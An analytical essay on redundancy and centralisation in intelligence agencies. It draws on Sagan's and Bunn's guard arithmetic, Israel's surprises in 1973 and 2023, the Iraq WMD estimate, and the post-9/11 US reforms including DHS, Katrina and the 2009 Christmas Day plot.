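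Institutional Investor's *Fail-Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* repeats two of Sagan's examples of the first danger. Extra engines protect an aircraft if one stops, but each could also explode and bring it down. Extra bodyguards protect a leader, but one of them may be working for the enemy. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being an infiltrator, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that a group of ten includes at least one. Agencies that share secrets with a second set of analysts run a similar risk of betrayal.

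Relying on others to keep watch is a familiar problem in intelligence. At Pearl Harbor, General Short and Admiral Kimmel each assumed that the other's service was doing so. In the example of three independent watchers, each one's miss rate could rise from 30 to about 67 per cent before the three together did no better than one diligent watcher. The shared blind spot removes much of that large margin.

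Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned how strongly. Sagan's illustration starts with a lone guard who is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn also considered guards who lose only 15 or 5 per cent of their current effectiveness each time. If their failures are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one guard succeeds is:

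| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points | Each loses 15% of current level | Each loses 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found Sagan's figures implausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think that six guards are useless. He also gave reasons why more guards might help. Guards who expect to lose may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. But Bunn had no data on the size of these effects, and recommended measuring them in exercises with mock attackers.

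Extra risk-taking is more dangerous when leaders overestimate their protection. If three watchers cut misses from 30 to 2.7 per cent, leaders could expose the country to about 11 times as many threats before they lost the benefit. If a shared blind spot leaves misses at 20 per cent, 1.5 times as many threats would cancel it. Leaders who believe the miss rate is 2.7 per cent when it is really 20 per cent could easily take on enough extra threats to leave the country worse off.

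Navid Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with growing numbers of guards and found support for two of the three objections. Common causes of failure could make extra guards harmful, and reduced effort offset some of the benefit of adding guards and made the common failures worse. Extra risk-taking did not make the system backfire. This ranking is suggestive at best because it depends on the simulation's assumptions, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which shared blindness causes most of the harm.

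### Israel in 1973

In 1973 Israel had several intelligence services, but Military Intelligence, part of the armed forces, had a near monopoly on the national estimate of whether war was likely. The Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, ran agents abroad but had no substantial analytical staff, and the Foreign Ministry's research department was small.

Military Intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the conception". It drew on good secret information about Egyptian policy, but President Anwar Sadat had since decided not to wait for the weapons. In early October Egypt massed its army beside the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's Southern Command, wrote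 two reports arguing that the exercise might conceal preparations for war. His superior did not pass them to headquarters.

The final warning came from the Mossad, whose chief met an Egyptian agent in London the night before the attack. It gave Israel only hours to mobilise, but it supports Landau's case. A separate service with its own source and a chief who could reach the prime minister's office delivered a warning while Military Intelligence was still doubtful.

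The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war, recommended pluralism, meaning that several bodies should assess the same threats. It called for stronger research staffs at the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry, and for the prime minister to have her own intelligence adviser. This would address the monopoly, though new analysts could still read the same reports and adopt the same conception. Siman-Tov's experience also suggests a different problem, because he already disagreed but worked for a man who could stop his reports.

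Military Intelligence could have set up rival teams of its own. Sah and Stiglitz consider a similar argument, that a hierarchy can always decentralise itself and must therefore be at least as good as a polyarchy. They reply that superiors who have the right to intervene will also feel obliged to, and that the two arrangements are equivalent only if the superiors firmly commit not to intervene.

After the war, Military Intelligence created a small review department, often called a devil's-advocate unit, to argue against its own assessments. Betts warned that listeners discount such advocates, so the unit's objections are only as useful as the facts and arguments that come with them. If the unit were free to agree, its disagreement would tell readers more, but it might also start to conform.

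### The American estimate on Iraq

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The estimate helped the government justify the invasion of March 2003, after which investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme. The United States had several agencies analysing the same questions, far more duplication than Israel had in 1973, but most of the agencies were wrong.

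One reason is that many of their reports came from the same source. In 2005, the official commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found that almost all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. His claims reached American analysts in about 100 reports. He later admitted he had made them up.

McKee explains the statistical mistake. A decision-maker may want to act only when the evidence is clearly above some threshold. More observations make her estimate more precise, but not if they are copies of observations she already has. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the laboratories exist, and that a report of them is four times as likely if they exist as if they do not. One such report raises the chance to 31 per cent. Three independent reports would raise it to 88 per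 cent, but three versions of one defector's story should leave it at 31. An analyst who cannot see that the reports have the same source will become too confident, so a rule that hides sources to protect them can create shared errors.

The dispute over aluminium tubes shows a different failure, because some agencies judged the evidence correctly. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength tubes. The CIA and several other agencies judged that they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories had experts on centrifuges, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and probably meant for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. After the invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

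The estimate recorded these dissents, but the majority view carried more weight. An Army intelligence centre with expertise in conventional weapons had wrongly said the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets, which seemed to give the CIA independent support. The Energy Department also weakened its own dissent by agreeing, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

Counting agencies was a poor way to settle a technical question. Suppose a specialist who is right 90 per cent of the time disagrees with three generalists who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The specialist's opinion is worth odds of 9 to 1. Even if the generalists are independent, their combined opinion is worth only 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, so the reader should believe the specialist. It would take six independent generalists to outweigh her, and generalists who all relied on the same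 report would count as one.

Critics disagree about where the error began. Garicano and Posner attribute it mainly to how the agencies were organised, though McKee quotes their concession that political pressure and other causes may have contributed more. McKee thinks such errors start with leaders, who decide what to look for, pay for it and control promotions. In his account, analysts therefore learn to support the leaders' theory, and agencies that compete may only be competing to support it. The 2005 commission found no analyst who had changed a judgement under political pressure, but accepted that the climate had not encouraged scepticism. McKee's theory could still be true, because analysts who anticipate what their leaders want do not need to be pressured, but this also makes the theory hard to test.

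The National Interest's *What Israel Can Learn from U.S. Intelligence Failures* places more blame on analytic standards. Analysts made fairly authoritative judgements about Iraq's weapons while acknowledging that they lacked critical information. Having several agencies do the same work does not correct this habit if they all share it.

### Israel in 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel by surprise and killed about 1,200 people. By then Israel had had almost fifty years to apply the Agranat reforms. A former lieutenant colonel in Military Intelligence writes in *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7* (JNS) that Military Intelligence, the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, all misunderstood Hamas's strategy and its ability to mount a large ground assault.

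Israel may have had fewer independent watchers over Gaza than it had intelligence agencies. The Mossad works mainly abroad, so it was probably not a full third watcher. The agencies also shared assumptions. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) compares the two surprise attacks and finds the same groupthink and contempt for the enemy, along with a confidence in technology that displaced cultural understanding. Roni Numa, a retired general whom the military asked to investigate the failures, also blames reliance on technology, according to *October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026).

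The National Interest article cites reports that Israeli officials had obtained a forty-page Hamas attack plan, which they codenamed "Jericho Wall", at least a year before Hamas attacked. Officials believed that Hamas could not carry out the plan and therefore would not try, but the attack closely matched it.

More evidence arrived on the night before the attack. Ynetnews' *October 7* reports that the military's investigation found at least five warning signs had reached Military Intelligence and Southern Command. Dozens of Israeli or other SIM cards became active across Gaza, rocket units moved, anti-tank forces changed position, senior Hamas officials behaved suspiciously, and its military chief, Mohammed Deif, went into an underground shelter. Officials found a separate explanation for each sign.

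Suppose an attack had a one-in-1,000 chance on any night, and each sign was three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. Any one sign would raise the chance to only about 0.3 per cent. Five independent signs would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the chance to about 20 per cent. The real figure was probably lower, because an exercise could have produced several of the signs at once, and officers who discussed them that night assumed Hamas was drilling. But even a much lower chance than 20 per cent would have justified waking the troops on the border.

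Ynetnews' *IDF probe* describes an inquiry into the fall of the Paga outpost on the border. The inquiry found that commanders there had also prepared for the wrong danger, concentrating on disturbances at the fence and not training troops for a large raid. During the raid, Hamas disabled surveillance systems in the sector, so a single attack could deprive commanders of several sources of information. This is the kind of common failure that Sagan feared.

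As in 1973, the attack followed a warning. According to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026), a warrant officer known as "V." had said that Hamas was prepared for a large surprise assault. On 4 October 2026, when the military finished its own investigations, its chief, Eyal Zamir, presented V. with a certificate and condemned "people-pleasing discourse, intellectual tyranny or the suppression of critical thinking". V. served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Military Intelligence, so the best-known dissent came from inside the dominant agency, not from the rivals that the Agranat reforms had strengthened.

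The investigations also lacked independence, because the military was examining itself. Three years after the attack, Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports critics' view that the delay made lost evidence and confused testimony more likely. An outside inquiry could also examine the politicians. Until one is held, the military's account of why its officers ignored the warnings deserves some caution.

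### What makes judgements independent

Separate sources matter most where everyone would otherwise depend on one informant or sensor. Two agencies do not need different spies for every question, which would be impossible in many countries, but their analysts need to know when two reports come from the same person. An agency can give each source a code number without revealing a name. Code numbers would have made it much easier to see how much of the case for Iraq's mobile laboratories came from Curveball.

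When watchers have to rely on the same sources, it helps if they use different methods. The Energy Department and the CIA examined the same tubes, but the Energy Department's engineers could judge whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge. In Gaza, a second agency that studied intercepted calls with the same assumptions would have added little, but people who read Hamas's speeches and plans as a guide to its intentions might have been more useful. Evaluators of AI models may likewise miss the same danger if they all use the same tests.

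Watchers with independent careers can act on what they find. If one superior appoints or promotes every watcher, his mistakes affect all of them. Sah and Stiglitz compare a hierarchy, in which the senior person chooses both his own successor and his subordinate's, with a polyarchy, in which each person chooses his own. The polyarchy more often ends up with one competent person and one incompetent one, rather than two of the same kind. For warning, where one competent watcher may be enough, that mixture is safer. But competition does not automatically improve separate agencies. Zegart points out that intelligence agencies rarely fear closure, so poor practices can survive beside better ones for years.

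A dissenter also needs access to someone who can act. Siman-Tov did not have it, and V.'s warning did not change the decision. The Energy and State departments were better placed because they could put their objections in the estimate, but its readers still had to decide whom to believe. A leader who receives a dissent therefore needs to know what evidence it depends on, how much the dissenters know about the subject, and how many agencies disagree.

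The National Interest article describes a 2015 study on how to provide this in Israel without a central agency. The study proposed a common process for presenting the agencies' estimates and clarifying their disagreements before the government debated them. It rejected a body with authority over the agencies because they might weaken their assessments to reach consensus. The article suggests that such a process might have led Israel to strengthen its defences around Gaza in 2023. But the heads of the agencies largely agreed about Hamas, so the process would have helped only if it had reached far enough below them to find V.

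## Why failures lead to calls for centralisation

After the 1973 war, an Israeli inquiry concluded that too few bodies were assessing the danger. But American inquiries into surprise attacks have tended to conclude that too many bodies each held part of the evidence and nobody was in charge of them all. The United States created new central bodies for this reason in 1947, 2002 and 2004. Each time, the existing agencies resisted, and the new body had little control over them.

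### The National Security Act of 1947

Reformers after Pearl Harbor wanted one agency to bring together intelligence from across the government, but the older intelligence organisations resisted. Zegart recounts that the departments of State, Justice, War and Navy joined forces to strip the proposed CIA of its power to coordinate them. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, opposed creating the agency at all. The law that created the CIA also merged the armed services under a single secretary, which was contentious in itself, and the New York Times called the battle over it "a brass-knuckle fight to the finish".

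The departments largely won. Congress put the CIA under the National Security Council, a new body whose members included heads of the organisations that the CIA was supposed to coordinate. The Act also allowed the older agencies to keep collecting, evaluating and distributing their own intelligence. The ban on internal security work protected the FBI's territory. It resulted partly from the FBI's lobbying and partly from many people's fear that the country might create its own Gestapo.

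Zegart concludes that the CIA was flawed from the start because its opponents helped to design it. Her argument is persuasive on coordination, but the ban on domestic work is harder to call a flaw. It reflected a choice to accept some risk of missing a threat in return for some protection against a secret police.

### The Department of Homeland Security

Within about six weeks of the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which changed the law on surveillance and information sharing. Only one senator voted against it. In November, Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, sent the White House a bolder plan, which would give the DCI direct control of the Defense Department's three largest intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The plan came from a review that President Bush had requested before the attacks. But Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense,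 opposed it, and it was soon dropped.

Bush had hoped to coordinate homeland security from a small White House office. With congressional elections approaching and a Democratic bill for a new department gaining support, he changed his mind. On 6 June 2002 he proposed a department that would merge 22 agencies and employ some 170,000 people. The agencies included the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the agency that handles disaster relief. It would be the largest reorganisation of the government since the 1940s.

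Members of Congress, including Bush's fellow Republicans, tried to keep agencies where their own committees could oversee them. One House committee voted to leave the Secret Service out of the merger, and another voted to leave out the Coast Guard and disaster relief. The secretary of health told a deputy to keep the health department from losing units. The two parties also fought over the employment rights of the new department's staff. The House leadership eventually gave the bill to a special panel, which overruled the committees, and the merger passed.

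The CIA and the FBI stayed outside the new department. Its intelligence division could not collect intelligence or assign tasks to other agencies, so it depended on what they chose to send. In January 2003, days after the first secretary took office, Bush announced a separate Terrorist Threat Integration Center under the DCI. Zegart points out that the center was to analyse terrorist threats, a job Congress had just assigned to the department.

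### The Commission and the law of 2004

Congress's inquiry into the 9/11 attacks recommended a powerful director of national intelligence in December 2002, but the recommendation led to no change for a year and a half. In the summer of 2004, during a presidential election campaign, George Tenet resigned as Director of Central Intelligence, a Senate committee published a harsh report on the Iraq estimate, and the 9/11 Commission issued its final report.

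Four of its five main recommendations begin with the word "unifying". The Commission wanted to unify:

- intelligence and operational planning against Islamist terrorism, at home and abroad, in a National Counterterrorism Center;
- the intelligence agencies, under a National Intelligence Director;
- the many people working on counterterrorism and what they knew, through a network for sharing information;
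- congressional oversight, which it also wanted to strengthen.

The fifth was to strengthen the FBI and homeland defences.

The director would have received the money for national intelligence, divided it among the agencies and put forward nominees to lead them. The Commission kept this post separate from that of CIA head, partly because the CIA competes for the same money, and one person should not be both advocate and judge. It admitted that a director without a large agency might have a weaker base of support. The counterterrorism centre would plan operations and assign agencies to carry them out.

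The Commission proposed that Congress oversee intelligence through either one joint committee or one committee in each house, with power over both policy and money. It also wanted each house to have a single main committee overseeing homeland security. At the time, leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees.

The Defense Department again led the resistance. On 21 October the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Richard Myers, wrote to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon needed to control the budgets of its intelligence agencies to support troops in the field. Senior defence officials had sent similar letters in 1992 and 1996, and had helped defeat the reform bills of those years. Senator Pat Roberts, a former Marine who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that the proposals would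 not harm that support. But two House committee chairmen opposed the bill so strongly that on 20 November the Speaker withdrew it from a vote.

The bill survived largely because the commissioners and victims' relatives kept campaigning publicly for it. Zegart calls them the first interest groups for intelligence reform in American history. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December. It created the director and the counterterrorism centre, but lawmakers had weakened the director's authority over money and staff to get it passed. The Act did not merge Congress's own committees.

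### Twelve studies and 340 recommendations

Most of these ideas were older than the attacks. The twelve studies that Zegart examined, published between 1991 and 2001, made 514 recommendations in all, of which 340 concerned intelligence. By September 2001, the government had acted on them as follows:

| Result | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
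| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Even the 10 per cent is generous, because several of the recommendations only urged someone to study a problem further.

The count shows that the lack of coordination was a common complaint years before the attacks, so the diagnosis behind the 2004 reforms was not invented afterwards. But it is weaker evidence for centralisation than it first appears, because only 94 of the 340 recommendations, or 28 per cent, were about making the agencies work together. Another 106 concerned staff and information sharing, 56 the setting of priorities, and 31 the use of human sources. Many of these changes needed no new central authority. One study suggested taking analysis away from the CIA so that the agency could concentrate on running spies.

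Agreement among the twelve studies also deserves some caution, because the studies are not independent if their members interviewed the same officials and read one another's reports. Some proposals may also have deserved to fail. The Commission itself listed lack of merit among the reasons past efforts had failed, along with weak presidential support and opposition from DCIs and defense secretaries.

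### From scattered clues to a single authority

The usual argument for centralising after an attack has four premises:

1. Before the attack, the relevant information was scattered among several agencies.
2. The scattering caused the failure.
3. A single authority would have joined the information and acted on it.
4. That authority would not bring faults as serious as those it removed.

Investigators can usually establish that information was scattered, because they can find the pieces in the files. It was certainly scattered in 1941 and 2001. But information can be scattered between agencies or between offices of the same agency. A new authority above the agencies deals more directly with the first problem, and most of the FBI's failures in 2001 happened inside the bureau.

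It is harder to show that scattering caused the failure. Everyone sees a successful attack, but agencies often keep quiet about the plots they stop, because publicity may expose an informant or a method. Suppose that terrorists attempt 100 plots and ten succeed. In nine of the ten, investigators find that the clues were scattered. The same ten attacks are consistent with both of these possibilities:

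| | Plots that succeeded | Plots stopped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If scattering makes no difference** | | | |
| Clues scattered | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| Clues in one place | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| **If scattering is dangerous** | | | |
| Clues scattered | 9 | 45 | 17% |
| Clues in one place | 1 | 45 | 2% |

In the upper half of the table, scattering the clues has no effect on whether a plot succeeds. Clues are scattered in nine out of ten failures only because they are scattered in nine out of ten plots. In the lower half, a plot is nearly eight times as likely to succeed when the clues are scattered. Investigators who study only the attacks cannot tell whether scattering made them more likely to succeed. Zegart, who blames organisation for the failure to prevent the 2001 attacks, acknowledged six years later that nobody could yet say how many al-Qaeda plots the authorities had stopped.

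Studying a single case avoids some of this difficulty. If the CIA had told the FBI about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000, agents could have looked for him much earlier, and we can see that without a list of foiled plots. But while a case history can show that scattered information mattered once, it can't show how often it matters or how many future attacks merging agencies would prevent.

Secrecy also makes the existing system look worse than a proposed one. The public knows about the existing system's failures but few of its successes, while the proposed system has no failures yet.

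### Would one authority have joined the clues?

The best case for centralisation is the Commission's finding that, in each of the missed opportunities it examined, nobody was managing the case. Nobody could call for intelligence from any agency, divide up the work, check progress and quickly take a dispute to someone who could settle it. The Commission also distinguished joint action from cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks the others for help. Agencies acting jointly define the problem together, so none has to know in advance what it needs from the others.

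The Commission illustrated this with an imaginary case that closely resembles the one in which the CIA lost track of suspects in Bangkok. The NSA learns that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. NSA experts at the counterterrorism centre help identify him and his companions. The centre then asks the CIA to follow them abroad, the Department of Homeland Security to watch the borders and the FBI to prepare at home. The centre remains responsible for the case wherever the travellers go.

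The Commission wrote, "Good people can overcome bad structures. They should not have to." Several people had come close to overcoming them. An agent in Phoenix wrote a perceptive memo that nobody had requested, and three analysts found the two hijackers' names by rereading old files on their own initiative. A system that relies on such effort will fail whenever the conscientious person is busy, on leave or in another job. Governments cannot count on having exceptional people in every post, and critics who say that better people matter more than better structures have no real answer to this.

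The shortage of experts strengthens the case for centralisation. By 2004 the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Homeland Security each had a unit analysing terrorism, and the FBI was building its own. They needed the same few experienced analysts and linguists, and they all put demands on the NSA. The calculation that favours duplicate teams is based on the assumption that adding one does not weaken the others. But if the number of experts is fixed for several years, a government can staff a second team only by taking people from the first.

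But the imaginary case starts after someone has recognised the traveller as a suspected terrorist who deserves attention. In 2000 and 2001, officials had to make that judgement while dealing with many other reports, and they often made it badly. A centre would be more likely to improve how officials handle suspects they have identified than how they identify them.

The FBI's example shows that units under a single chief can still fail to combine their information. Zegart explains this with the sociological idea of structural secrecy. As an organisation divides its work among specialists, each unit understands less of what the others do. Managers respond with standard reports and computer systems, but these tend to leave out whatever does not fit their format, so senior people may not know what their own staff have found. This fits the FBI's failure to connect its three leads in the summer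 of 2001. Merging agencies can therefore move the barrier between them inside a single organisation, where outsiders may find it harder to see.

### The faults a central authority may bring

The Commission acknowledged that its counterterrorism centre "may concentrate too much power in one place" and said that a law or presidential order would have to set limits. These limits would help prevent abuse of power, but a central body that obeys them can still be wrong.

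Reviewing the Commission's report for the New York Times in August 2004, Richard Posner argued that centralising intelligence would probably slow its delivery to the president, reduce competition between analysts and limit the number of threats that received serious attention. The president would also see fewer interpretations of ambiguous evidence. Posner blamed the failure to connect the clues on the volume of information, legitimate secrecy and the habit of hoarding information, rather than on the lack of one person in charge. A new director can perhaps reduce hoarding, but can do much less about the other two.

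The law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell applied the argument to Congress as well as to the agencies. In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), she treated unification and redundancy as a trade-off, since overlapping bodies can insure against one another's mistakes. She also asked reformers to consider the effects on civil liberties and democratic accountability, which they can easily overlook when looking for the most efficient structure.

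Her argument is a useful counter to the demand for a single overseer, but the 88 committees are a poor example of redundancy. Many of them oversaw different parts of the homeland security department, so each could assume that another was watching the whole department. One witness told the Commission this was perhaps the largest obstacle to the department's development. One committee in each house would remove most of the burden and still leave two overseers, provided they did not rely on the same briefings.

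Lerner also warns that removing barriers between agencies increases the risk of betrayal. Lax rules on compartments had let Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, read a huge range of documents. Lerner adds that analysts who must consult every other agency may spend much of their week in meetings, and that so many editors may remove a bold argument. He bases the point about editors on his experience as a junior lawyer and says he has never worked in intelligence, so it is a reasonable guess rather than evidence.

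Reorganisation takes time and attention. The Commission used this argument to reject a separate domestic intelligence agency, which it said would distract the officials fighting terrorism while the danger was high, and would make sharing information harder. Yet when critics said that a country at war should not reorganise its intelligence agencies, the Commission replied that the United States had created the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Second World War. Both answers could be right if the benefits outweighed the disruption for the new director but not for the new agency, but the Commission had no way to measure those benefits.

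### The opposite lesson from Enron

Less than three months after the September 11 attacks, the energy company Enron went bankrupt amid an accounting scandal. Lerner compares Congress's responses to the two disasters. Congress removed barriers between the intelligence agencies because it decided they had kept too far apart, but after Enron's collapse it built barriers because it decided the people around the company had been too close.

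The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from doing other work for the companies they audit, and required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate every five years. It also required listed companies to have independent audit committees, protected employees who reported fraud, and led to rules that shielded financial analysts from pressure by their firms' investment bankers.

As Lerner says, both remedies make sense at first sight. Investors rely on an auditor to distrust the company, whereas the public wants CIA and FBI officers to help each other. But the intelligence agencies also have to check one another's judgements, and some distance helps them do that. And auditors may learn useful things about a company by doing other work for it. In both fields, separation can keep people from making the same mistakes, but it can also keep them from sharing what they know.

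Enron also shows how an outcome can change people's opinion of an organisation. In 2000 Fortune ranked the company first in America for innovation. Commentators admired its fierce internal competition, including its practice of dismissing the lowest-rated tenth of staff each year. After the bankruptcy, critics blamed this practice for the company's corruption, though General Electric had used a similar one and was thriving. Finding out whether the practice was harmful would require comparing many companies that used it with many that did not, just as a study of intelligence would have to include foiled plots as well as attacks.

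A failure seems to turn people against whatever arrangement was in place. American intelligence was dispersed, so its failures led to calls for centralisation. Israel had one dominant agency and turned towards several after 1973. The existing arrangement may really be at fault, so reform is not always a mistake. But a call for centralisation after dispersed agencies fail is weak evidence that centralisation works better, since people would probably have called for dispersal if a central agency had failed.

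### What politicians gain

Creating an agency is a visible response to a disaster, because it has a name, a budget and a director whom the president can introduce on television. Teaching FBI agents to search their files attracts much less attention, even if it does more good. One congressional staff member told Zegart that the administration pressed for the PATRIOT Act because it wanted to look as if it was doing something, and that it made no effort to match the law to the causes of the attacks.

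A director also gives Congress and the public one person to hold responsible. This is partly a benefit, because an official who knows he will be blamed has good reason to watch the whole system. But it can also be convenient for everyone else, particularly if the director lacks the power to prevent the next failure. Organisational structure is also convenient to blame. Lerner observes that the Commission, whose members came from both parties and wanted a unanimous report, avoided being too critical of prominent politicians and criticised organisations instead. Those criticisms may still be correct, but readers have reason to ask what the Commission left out.

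In ordinary times, political incentives mostly favour keeping existing arrangements. Voters rarely reward a president for changing how intelligence agencies manage their staff, and a president who tries must fight his own secretary of defense. Members of Congress gain influence from having many agencies to oversee, because each agency supports its own committees. The Commission said that committee assignments matter to members almost as much as the boundaries of their districts, which helps explain why Congress was more willing to unify the agencies than its own oversight of them. An attack makes inaction politically damaging for a while, but the officials who would lose power remain, and they know the details better than the public does.

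These pressures explain why a disaster can produce a strong demand for a central authority but result in a weak authority. The public and the victims' families want someone in charge. The president and Congress can satisfy much of that demand by creating the post, and then satisfy the existing agencies by limiting what its holder can do. The CIA's general counsel complained in 1948 that the DCI could only ask for cooperation. A former official told Zegart much the same about the powers over money and staff that the 2004 law gave the director of national intelligence: "You're right back to cajoling, wheedling, trying to get cooperation."

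## What the US reforms after 2001 changed

Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) more power than the DCI had held, but much less than the 9/11 Commission wanted. The 2004 Act let the DNI decide what went into the national intelligence budget and veto nominees to run the NSA and the satellite and imagery agencies. Previously, the secretary of defense had been free to ignore the DCI's objections to such nominees.

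Most of the money still reached the agencies through their own departments. The director could move money out of a department without its head's agreement only if the total was less than $150 million a year and less than 5 per cent of the department's national intelligence funds. He could transfer up to 100 people to a new intelligence centre in its first year. The Act also required the president to ensure that the director respected the legal responsibilities of cabinet secretaries, which gave the Defense Department grounds for resisting him.

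The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) did not run the CIA, the one agency the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) had commanded. *The Future of Intelligence*, a collection of essays (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023), traces a long rivalry between the DNI and the CIA director to the Act, which split the DCI's job between them. Relations improved under the second pair to hold the posts, but their organisations never worked together seamlessly.

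The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), part of the DNI's office, could plan operations and assign tasks to other agencies, but could not direct how they carried them out. Its main strength was its access to information. Two senators describe it as the only intelligence agency that could read both law-enforcement information and every intelligence database, in a statement attached to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010).

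The NCTC also kept the central database of known and suspected terrorists. Officials chose some of these people for a smaller watchlist. From that watchlist they chose some for the No Fly List and others for the Selectee List, which meant extra searches at airports. At the end of 2009 the database held about 550,000 names and the No Fly List fewer than 4,000. The FAA's list had contained 12 names on the day of the 2001 attacks, so the pooling of information had improved.

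The secretary of homeland security could give orders to the agencies that Congress had merged into his department, but he had little new money to spend on them. According to Perrow (2006), in *The Disaster after 9/11*, the department's advertised budget was $40 billion, but about a third went to other bodies, such as the Pentagon, and five of the merged agencies had brought $19 billion with them. That left at most about $8 billion for everything else. The department also struggled to recruit. The administration announced that 795 people from the FBI's cybersecurity office would move there, but only 22 did.

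### Homeland Security and Hurricane Katrina

Perrow, a sociologist who studied how organisations fail, thought Congress had chosen the wrong remedy. He preferred the small White House office that President Bush set up in October 2001, provided the president strongly supported it. He thought leaders could coordinate a small organisation through central orders if its members did similar work, but not a huge one with many different tasks. In his view, the leaders of a huge organisation should make their aims clear, ensure that information circulates, and let the units act.

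The new department had to integrate 650 computer systems, and Bush gave it four months to open. Its agencies had to take on security work while continuing their old jobs, often with little extra money. Security grew from 10 to 50 per cent of the Coast Guard's activity on the river at Pittsburgh. Nationally, the Coast Guard's effort against drug smuggling fell by 60 per cent after the attacks, and its enforcement of fishing rules fell by 38 per cent. Some of this shift may have been sensible, and the threat would have required some of it even without a merger.

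The merger also included the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which deals with natural disasters. In 2002 researchers at the Brookings Institution warned that FEMA would become worse at its existing job as the larger department diverted the agency's attention to terrorism. Three years later Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people, and FEMA was slow to help the survivors.

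Perrow says it "seems plausible" that the merger, the new emphasis on terrorism and the administration's neglect of natural disasters together account for much of this failure. He adds that inexperienced political appointees held posts at FEMA. Katrina is a weak test of the merger, because a president who cared little about natural disasters could have neglected an independent FEMA too.

The merger's defenders could point out that FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent. The Coast Guard, which belonged to the same department as FEMA in 2005, rescued more than 30,000 people after Katrina. A Senate inquiry recommended replacing FEMA with a stronger agency that would stay inside the department and draw on its other resources. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA in the department and restricted the secretary's power to take away its functions.

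The Coast Guard's success shows that joining the department did not ruin every agency's disaster work. But it also fits Perrow's broader argument, because the Coast Guard had kept its own chain of command and trusted local commanders to act without waiting for orders.

A merger also cannot bring together every agency that an emergency may require. When someone sent anthrax through the post in 2001, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the national public health agency, needed the FBI's help. A CDC official found the right office only because she had happened to befriend an FBI agent at an unrelated conference. Neither agency later joined Homeland Security, so the merger would not have solved her problem. Perrow recommends frequent joint exercises so that people from different agencies can get to know one another before they need help.

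### The Christmas Day plot

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to blow up an airliner as it descended towards Detroit. His bomb caught fire but did not destroy the aircraft, and people on board overpowered him. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had supplied the bomb. A month earlier his father had gone to the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, to warn officials about him, and embassy staff had recommended putting him on the No Fly List.

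The Senate committee identified fourteen points of failure, which fall into six groups:

| Kind of failure | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reports did not reach people who needed them | 3 | The CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attack; an FBI analyst could not open relevant files because someone had set up her computer account wrongly |
| Staff did not search thoroughly | 2 | A CIA office made only a limited search for the name |
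| Analysts did not connect reports | 3 | NCTC and CIA analysts did not link the father's warning to other intelligence |
| Officials did not use the watchlists or revoke the visa | 4 | The NCTC's watchlisting office did not look for further evidence |
| An agency did not collect more intelligence | 1 | The NSA did not pursue possible leads |
| Analysts concentrated on another danger | 1 | They expected the Yemeni branch to attack American interests in Yemen |

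Better pooling would have most directly addressed the three failures in the top row. It could also have helped with the searches, since analysts had to search several databases with poor tools. But Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr found that the NCTC and the CIA each had access to all the relevant reports, yet neither agency connected them.

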